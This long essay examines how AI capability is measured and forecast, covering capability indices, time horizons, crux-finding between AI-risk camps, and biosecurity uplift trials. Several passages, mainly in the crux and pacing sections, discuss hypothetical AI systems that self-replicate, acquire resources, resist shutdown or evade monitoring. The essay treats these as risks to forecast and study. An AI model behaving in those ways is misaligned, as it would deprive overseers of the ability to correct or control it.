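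Models are improving at this work too. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from clearly below it a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with a finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful, so the result depends heavily on who sets the standard. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

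Unsurprisingly, models do better on tasks where a computer can check the answer, since developers can train them most easily on those tasks. The time horizon is therefore a decent proxy in forecasting questions about well-specified software work, but a poor one for the ability to choose what to work on.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the difference by comparing horizons that other people had extrapolated from the ECI with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI does on real work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that they lagged by about a year and a half. Naam argues that they grow more slowly, so the gap is widening.

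The comparison is a fair criticism of forecasts that apply benchmark horizons to ordinary jobs, but METR had already cautioned against that. METR writes on its own page that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Naam's ratios also depend on converting one scale into another beyond the range where anyone had measured both. They are stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements.

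### Do the two scales agree?

Ho and colleagues checked how well the abilities behind the index predict METR's horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both figures and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks explained less, with a median of 62% across the 18 with enough data. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

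This agreement is somewhat informative, because METR's scale uses human working time and the index doesn't. But the two measures aren't independent, since both rely heavily on coding and mathematics. Any two quantities that rise steadily for several years will also correlate. The relation dates from before METR's first suite saturated, so it is a weak basis for converting today's index values into hours.

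### When old values change

A question writer might ask whether any AI model will reach 170 on the ECI before 2029. One difficulty is that Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model as results come in, so index values aren't final. Its *FAQ* says that values may shift even for AI models with no new data.

In the earlier example, suppose someone corrects the old exam's answer key and model B's score falls from 88% to 82%. B's ability drops to 1.5, the new exam's difficulty drops to 2.5, and C's ability drops from 4 to 3.5, even though C's results haven't changed. If a question had asked whether any model would reach 4, C would have resolved it as YES before the correction but fallen short after it.

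The gap between the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, defines the index's unit, so scores can also move when new data changes the estimate of that gap. If the gap shrank by 10%, a model at 170 would move to about 172. The effect grows with distance from the anchors, and most forecasting questions concern scores far from them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes keeping the anchors as the "rough plan", and the *FAQ* says that Epoch AI may revisit them.

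METR has also revised its figures. In January 2026, a larger task suite changed its estimates for existing models, and in March it corrected a statistical mistake. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on the January update, reports that the estimated pace went from a doubling every seven months, or about threefold a year, to about tenfold a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours when Cotra made her January forecast. After a year, that would grow to about 16 hours at the old pace and about 50 at the new one. A forecaster judging whether the horizon would pass 24 hours could have gone from doubtful to confident because of a change in method.

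Each revision of a published value uses more evidence, so a reader who wants to know about AI should prefer the corrected number. But forecasters need a fixed target, and the resolver has to choose between the value on the day of publication and the value on the day the question closes. A snapshot of the published table makes the publication-day value easy to check, but it also keeps any errors in the table.

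Another reply is that some features of these scales change much less than others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data while treating the human completion times as uncertain. If those times were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

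A factor of 2.3 in either direction turns the 27-hour figure into a range from 12 hours to 62, which is wide for a question with a threshold in hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, though, it moves the date on which models cross any threshold by only about four months. A question about whether the longest horizon will grow eightfold over the next year, with both measurements on the same suite, would avoid most of the problem, because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. It would still fail if the suite saturated before the year was over. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that he couldn't test and that could change the doubling time.

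### Who picks the tests, and who keeps running them

The choice of benchmarks can determine which model ranks higher on a capability index. Suppose model X has an ability of 6 in coding and 4 in mathematics, and model Y has 4 in coding and 5 in mathematics. If the index uses one benchmark for each subject, and the benchmarks are otherwise similar, each model's score is near the average of its two abilities, so X leads by about 5 to 4.5. With three mathematics benchmarks and one for coding, Y leads by about 4.75 to 4.5.

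Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. Their method uses a benchmark's total score instead of results on individual items, so splitting a benchmark in two roughly doubles the weight of its problems.

Epoch AI's main reply is to use many benchmarks, since a company would find it much harder to tune a model for dozens of tests than for one. It looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Developers may report only their best results, so Epoch AI adds its own test runs and scores from independent rankings. It has also said it plans to let users build an index from benchmarks they choose, so they could check whether a result depends on the selection. These steps don't remove errors that the benchmarks share. If leaks raise the scores of all new models on most tests, the index will show those models as more capable than they are.

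A scale also needs someone to maintain it. METR warns readers not to treat its published horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR's page at one point listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon. The outcome of a prediction market on the longest horizon METR will have published by December 31 therefore depends partly on METR's workload.

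If Epoch AI stopped updating the ECI, others could probably continue it, because Epoch AI has published the code and many of the scores come from public sources. METR has also published its analysis code and raw results, but it keeps many tasks private to prevent leaks. Outsiders can recalculate old horizons, as ErnestScribbler did, but can't measure a new model.

A model needs four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI value, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would get no value. Epoch AI would presumably add harder benchmarks, but that would take time, and several models would need scores on them before their difficulty could be estimated well. A question about the index could therefore stay unresolved just after the kind of jump in capability it was meant to detect.

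### Measuring whether progress is speeding up

Many people want an index mainly to find out whether AI progress is accelerating. That requires a more informative scale than ranking models does. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, the way each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Without one, he thinks, claims that AI is improving exponentially or stalling have no firm basis.

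The two scales in this section illustrate his point. Suppose each new model gains 5 ECI points and doubles the time horizon. Progress would look linear on a chart of index points and exponential on a chart of hours, even though both charts rank the same models in the same order. The ECI's steps are equal because of the choice of a logistic curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

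Epoch AI partly concedes this, saying that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about needn't rise in proportion. The best defence of the index is that a change in its trend can still be informative if the trend had been steady for years. Ho and colleagues found a possible change in April 2024, when frontier ability went from growing by 0.35 of their units a year to growing by 0.69. This was a few months before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Someone who had extended the earlier trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

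A forecasting question on acceleration would still be fragile. The measured speed-up was 1.95-fold, so a question using Ho and colleagues' twofold threshold would have narrowly resolved NO. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. The same caution applies to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), which reports a speed-up on Anthropic's own version of the index, though METR may have used a more reliable test.

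### Using a scale to pace development

Such scales could be used beyond forecasting, to set limits on AI development. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). He proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit resembles a resolution criterion, except that a company has to stop when it is met.

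In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responds for the company and publishes its own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also doesn't depend on a benchmark that might saturate. He mainly objects that it doesn't capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

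oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the piece, tabulates the figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart on the index. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, with index values of 130, 133 and 140.

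Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. He adds that a limit on loss could push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to gain the same ability. He proposes tracking general capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on all three with OpenAI and others.

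The case against relying on loss alone is convincing, given how far apart GPT-4o and o1 are. But outsiders can't easily check the alternative, which matters more for a binding limit than for a forecast. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, Anthropic's index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few results link it to the public data, so its values aren't directly comparable with the ECI. Companies are usually tempted to inflate their scores, but a company approaching a limit would have a reason to want a low score, which it could get by testing a model with too little time or poor tools.

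## Groups of questions and what their answers reveal

A capability index combines test scores, but many things people want to know about AI, such as whether it is making relations between countries more dangerous, have no test. Forecasters can still study a vague concept like that by asking about several signs of it. Philip Tetlock proposed tournaments built on *clusters* of short-term questions. Each question would be easy to resolve, and together the answers could make one side of a large debate more plausible.

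The argument for clusters of questions is that each question can mislead for a different reason. A question about AI revenue misleads if prices change, and one about a benchmark misleads if the test answers leak. If these errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out when the answers to the questions are combined.

### From a scenario to an index

In *Future Indices* (2020), Page, Aiken and Murdick turned a simplified version of Tetlock's proposal into a procedure. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose forecasting site, Foretell, had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students.

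They began with three scenarios for 2025. In one, called "Domestic & Securitized", tensions between the US and China rise while the AI industry declines and comes to depend on defence money. They then listed the drivers that would lead to each scenario, such as rising tensions or more defence spending on AI research. Tensions can't be observed directly, so they chose four existing statistics to track them, including trade between the two countries.

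The forecasters predicted each of these figures, and the team compared the predictions with an extrapolation of past data. For trade in 2021, the crowd's forecast was $505 billion, $142 billion below the extrapolation. The extrapolation's 95% confidence interval was $156 billion wide, so the *trend departure* was 142/156, or 0.9. Dividing by the interval's width puts dollars, visas and opinion polls on one scale and gives less weight to departures in volatile figures.

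| Sign of US–China tensions | Trend departure | Equal weights | Trade weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less trade | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Fewer O visas (for exceptional ability) for Chinese nationals | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
| More unfavourable US opinion of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| More Chinese flights into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| **Index** | | **0.6** | **0.8** |

Both sets of weights are defensible, and both show that tensions were rising faster than the trend. But how much faster depends on which set is used, and that would matter to anyone who had set a threshold of 0.7.

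Page and colleagues chose not to average the drivers into a score for each scenario because, with so few measures, a second round of averaging would magnify the errors from choosing and weighting them. They judged the two scenarios with rising tensions the most likely. A plain average of each scenario's drivers would have reversed that conclusion, giving 0.9 to the scenario in which tensions fall, and 0.3 and −0.9 to the other two. The reversal would have come from one driver, the growth of remote work in technology. Its departure of 5.2 rested on a single measure from the middle of a pandemic, the share of software jobs that allowed remote work.

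CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* reports encouraging results from the first 16 of these questions to resolve, but some stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters may have seen part of the data. The results also concern only the individual figures. They can't show whether the four signs together amount to "tensions", because nobody has a separate measure of tensions to compare them with.

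Sempere recommends the same approach for AI, for example by asking about several definitions of general AI and summarising the answers. He notes that this costs more, that forecasting a set of very similar questions can be dull, and that some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", remain ambiguous even with several questions.

### When five questions count as one

Very similar questions have a worse problem than dullness. Suppose that someone averages k questions, that each has an error of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The average is then as accurate as this many unrelated questions:

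k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Correlation between errors | 5 questions are worth | 20 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Five questions about one benchmark family, such as editions of the Contract Review Exam, could easily belong in the bottom row because they share a format, graders and probably leaks. Writing 15 more of them would add almost no information. Five questions with a correlation of 0.2 provide more information than twenty with a correlation of 0.5, so someone with time to write one more question should look for a different kind of evidence.

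Yes-or-no questions also lose value when they overlap, even modestly, as the tests for general AI do. Suppose a reader is 30% confident that AI can do contract work, and each question has an 80% chance of a YES if it can and a 30% chance if it can't. One YES raises the reader's confidence to 53%, and five raise it to 98% if the questions are unrelated.

Now suppose all five questions use the same exam family, and that if AI lacks the ability, there is a 25% chance that leaked answers produce a YES on every one. Even if a capable system were certain to pass all five, five YES answers would raise the reader's confidence to only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25), or 63%. The four extra questions add at most ten percentage points, compared with 45 if the questions were unrelated.

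Nobody knows r when writing the questions. It can't be estimated from past scores either, because r depends on whether the *errors* move together, and scores on two sound benchmarks would move together as well. A question writer can only ask what single event would spoil several questions at once. Near-duplicate questions provide some protection against annulment, but questions on the same benchmark tend to be annulled together.

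### Choosing questions by what they would reveal

A varied group of questions should include some whose answers would change people's minds. A *crux* is a question whose answer would shift the beliefs of people who disagree about a larger one. To find cruxes, the Forecasting Research Institute measures a question's *value of information* (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to change their belief about the larger question. The institute uses a logarithmic scale because it thinks a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

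Let U be the larger event and Q a YES on the nearer question. Then:

VOI = P(Q) × D(P(U given Q), P(U)) + P(not Q) × D(P(U given not Q), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new belief p and an old belief q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower the estimate to 15.7% for her beliefs to be consistent, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

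With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.00797 for a YES and 0.00267 for a NO, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045. The most Alice could learn is whether the catastrophe happens, which would have a VOI of 0.217 for someone at 20%. The question would therefore settle about 2% of her uncertainty, which was typical of the best questions the institute found for people as worried as she is.

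### A search for cruxes between two camps

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they debated on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Everyone then spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four more detailed ones.

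The two camps barely changed their estimates. The median sceptic went from a 0.10% chance of catastrophe to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the reason they moved so little.

The best crux for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade being switched off. For each question, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the expected narrowing for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The pair in the middle on this question, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these chances of catastrophe:

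| | Blake | Yael | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| After a YES | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| After a NO | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A YES would push the two further apart, but they jointly gave it only a 22% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. They appear to have calculated a 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap. A plain average of the gaps in the table gives about 1.0 point. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

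A much better crux is possible in principle. Suppose two people agreed on what an event would imply about the risk, but one thought it would almost certainly not happen and the other gave it an even chance. Learning whether it happened would settle most of their argument. The project found no such event before 2030. Both camps also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

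That explains why ordinary capability questions did poorly. Learning whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030 would have reduced the median concerned participant's uncertainty about catastrophe by 0.3%, and the median sceptic's not at all. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, and by the participants' own figures this should hardly have changed either group's view of the risk.

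The wording of questions also mattered. Both camps thought it was important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation as a means to other goals. But a question about whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value for the median member of either camp. One participant said such a demonstration wouldn't be very hard. METR's question addressed much the same worry and ranked first.

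For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would have become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't have changed, so this question would be expected to *widen* the gap between the camps.

More optimistically, Rosenberg and colleagues report that at least half of the concerned camp had some question that would settle 5% of their uncertainty, and at least half of the sceptics had one that would settle 10%. These figures probably overstate how informative the questions are, because picking each person's highest result from more than 30 rough forecasts also favours results that are high by chance.

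Two people who answer the same conditional question may also have different events in mind. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a YES on "Will an AI resist being shut down?" as a system defying governments, while a sceptic pictures a system that meets the criteria only on a technicality. *All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* adds that people often disagree because they see the world differently, which a fixed list of questions can miss. More precise criteria would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

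### Conditional trees

If one crux settles 5% of someone's uncertainty, ten might settle half of it or hardly more than 5%, depending on how much they overlap. The adversarial collaboration didn't collect forecasts on combinations of answers, so its results can't show how much the cruxes would settle together.

The institute has worked on *conditional trees*, which start from today's estimate of a risk and branch at each event that would raise or lower it. McCaslin and colleagues built theirs from interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening by a given date that would greatly raise the interviewee's estimate of extinction risk, starting with an early date and moving to later ones. Question writers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

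Superforecasters then considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. Their average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94%. It would rise to 10%, about 10.7 times as high, if all four warning signs appeared, and fall to 0.3%, about 0.3 times as high, if none did. However, the case with all four signs is also the least like anything they had experience judging.

The averages depend heavily on individuals. Only seven people completed the survey, and one person's risk estimate of 4.2% adds 0.6 percentage points to an average over seven. The top-ranked question for 2030 has the same weakness. It asked whether AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from doing things such as voting or using their money, and on average it would settle 3.6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty. The figure was 25% for one of the eight respondents and averaged only about 0.5% for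 the other seven. The respondent with the 25% figure gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

Experts and superforecasters also valued different questions. Learning whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 would reduce the uncertainty of the four experts who answered by about 4%, but that of the superforecasters by only 0.1%. The exact rankings are unreliable with groups this small. The method is more useful for producing new questions, though that takes a lot of work.

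### Do near-term answers help with the long run?

The answer to a near-term question can inform a long-run judgement in two ways. It can provide evidence about AI, as a crux does. It can also show who forecasts well, and so whose view of the distant future deserves more trust.

Nobody has yet properly checked whether people respond to cruxes as they say they will, since most of the questions resolve in 2030. There is one small hint from the collaboration that they may not. Three concerned participants lowered their risk estimates because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI after GPT-4's release. Yet on a question about public concern, concerned participants' median risk estimate was higher if public concern grew (25%) than if it didn't (20.5%). That question had its own threshold, so the two results may not conflict.

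There is more evidence on trust. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 questions that have resolved. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

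| Observed AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were also more worried, with a median estimate of a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, against 0.38% for the superforecasters. Across all 38 questions, the institute found no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so the results don't show that the more worried group deserves more trust.

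Given this null result, nobody can currently dismiss either view of extinction risk with the popular argument that its holders are worse forecasters. The tournament's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

The 38 questions mix subjects, so the result doesn't show that accuracy on AI questions is uninformative about AI risk. The experts expected faster change, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. An overall score averages the errors across subjects. Looking only at the four AI results would avoid that, but they all reflect the same rapid progress in language models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 1.6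 unrelated questions, which is very little to judge anyone on.

Luck could also hide a real correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates. Suppose the true correlation were 0.3, but skill accounted for only a fifth of the variation in short-run scores. The measured correlation would then be about 0.3 × √0.2, or 0.13. With 169 people the standard error is about 0.08, so a correlation that small could easily have gone undetected in the tournament.

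Even a large and precise test over a few years might reward the wrong habits. Sempere points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term questions and possibly a bad one for long-term ones. He imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening. If that is the chance each year, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen within ten years, and someone who always forecast 0% will then have a better record than someone who correctly forecast 2%. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The additional questions that resolve in 2030, including one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will judge, will allow a somewhat better test.

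### Weighting the answers

Once a group of questions has resolved, someone still has to combine the answers. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contained many predictions about AI for specific dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares those for 2025 with what happened. It gives each prediction a pace, where 100% means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast.

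For the same predictions and outcomes, the pace was 58% to 66% when averaged within categories first and then across them, and the headline figure is about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Suppose, for example, that a scenario makes four predictions about computing power (all at 100%), one about a benchmark (50%), and one about how much AI speeds up research (30%). The mean of the six predictions is 80%, but the mean of the three categories is 60%. Computing power dominates the first mean because the scenario's writers happened to make more predictions about it.

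Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the average over individual predictions a worse indicator. They are probably right, for the same reason that five questions about one exam shouldn't count five times. But the categories are also a choice, and a different grouping would give a different number. In July 2026 they added that newer data put the pace at about 75%, which matches the earlier mean only by coincidence.

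The choice affects the dates people take from the exercise. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic at 75% gives mid-2027 to late 2028. Their forecast is later than either simple extrapolation, mainly because they expect growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow.

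Changing how predictions are weighted can't correct a faulty grade on any one of them. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 85% by mid-2025, and the best was 74.5%, which counts as slow progress. But OpenAI's later audit implied that a system that hadn't memorised answers could score only about 84%. The grade for METR's time horizons depended on which prediction counted, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 66% of the predicted pace when measured against that graph, and 104% when measured against a typical run of the model behind it.

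If forecasters set the categories and weights when they make their predictions, nobody can choose them later to get a preferred answer. Lifland and Kokotajlo published every quantitative prediction and its outcome in a spreadsheet, so readers who disagree with their weights can at least apply their own.

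## Questions about dangerous capabilities

People who look for cruxes in the AI debate are often worried about a particular harm, such as an engineered epidemic or AI research that speeds up until nobody can supervise it. Most forecasting questions are about something earlier and easier to check rather than the harm itself, and the answer bears on the harm only if several further assumptions hold.

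### From an exam to an incident

The table orders four kinds of question by how close they come to the harm.

| What the question measures | Example of a YES | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exam-style test | AI outscores virologists on a written test | A model can give expert answers | Whether anyone could act on them |
| A human uplift trial | Novices with AI complete more laboratory tasks than novices without it | AI helps people do part of the work | Whether someone who means harm would get the model and finish the rest |
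| An effect on real work | A company's research goes twice as fast | Results have changed outside a test | How much of the change AI caused, and whether it is dangerous |
| An incident | A human-caused epidemic kills 100,000 people | The harm has happened | Whether AI contributed |

Questions lower in the table are more relevant, but they usually take longer to resolve, and by the last row it is too late to prevent the harm.

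### The virology exam

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, tests the ability to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to each expert's specialities.

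Before anyone knew o3's result, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about such thresholds. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

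Most survey participants expected AI models to reach the threshold after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that this had happened by April 2025, within months of the survey. A strict resolver might still have hesitated to count it, because the institute describes the threshold in one place as matching the team and in another as outperforming it.

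The two risk estimates also imply that an early pass seemed unlikely. The 1.5% figure was conditional on AI passing by early 2026. Anyone who put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% after such a pass could give the pass at most a 20% chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%.

### What novices managed in the laboratory

High scores on the VCT are alarming mainly if people can use the answers. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site tested this with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that model part of the work of recreating a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed.

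The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three, compared with 5.2% of the group with AI. If the groups were about equal in size, that is five people compared with four.

With so few successes, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 6. AI could therefore have nearly doubled the success rate, but the forecasts still look much too high. The median forecaster had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and the 17 virologists did worst, at 30% and 40%.

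*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on the trial, adds that AI helped novices start tasks and get further through the procedures. It also suggests that exam and laboratory results differ because experts write the exam questions in technical language, so the questions already contain much of what a novice wouldn't know to ask. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

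Researchers can also run an uplift trial on the exams themselves. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight benchmarks, including the VCT, with ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific training. Such a trial tests whether a novice can get good answers out of a model, which the model's own score doesn't establish. But participants do all the work on a computer, so even a large gain wouldn't show whether they could carry out an experiment.

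A forecasting question about the next laboratory trial could easily resolve NO even if AI had become more helpful. After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the true rates in 2030 were 11% with AI and 5% without, a trial of the same size would find a statistically significant difference just over a quarter of the time. Finding one 80% of the time would require over 600 participants. A NO also goes out of date quickly. Active Site tested models from summer 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026.

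### How the evidence changed estimates of risk

Both surveys collected estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

| What respondents assumed or had learned | Median risk in 2028 | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | Williams and colleagues |
| AI matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% | Williams and colleagues |
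| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | Williams and colleagues |
| The same, with stronger safeguards | 0.4% | Williams and colleagues |
| Before the laboratory results | 0.3% | Parry and colleagues |
| After the laboratory results | 0.2% | Parry and colleagues |
| A repeat in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% | Parry and colleagues |
| A repeat in which half of participants succeed | 1.3% | Parry and colleagues |

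The 1.5% looks too high next to the other figures. A model that passes a written exam may not enable half of non-experts to make a virus, so a pass should normally be less worrying than proof that it does. But the median expert was slightly more worried by the pass. Medians from 46 people are noisy, and some experts may have taken an early pass as a sign that AI was improving quickly at everything. A strong exam score might also matter more for trained biologists' abilities than for novices'. But in the later survey, a fivefold gain in novices' laboratory success only about doubled the experts' risk estimate, which suggests that they gave the exam too much weight.

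The later survey is also a rough check on whether people change their minds as they say they will. AI had already passed the VCT threshold when Parry and colleagues first asked, and the median estimate was still 0.3%. The mix of respondents differed from the earlier study, and some may not have known about o3's result, but the estimates show no sign of the fivefold increase that the earlier answers implied. The laboratory results had a small effect in the expected direction. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

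### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI that speeds up AI research could be dangerous because each model would help build a stronger successor sooner, leaving people less time to test and control each one. From August to October 2026, METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic. The company supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and staffing figures, and METR interviewed roughly 15 employees.

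METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years from October 2023.

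The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

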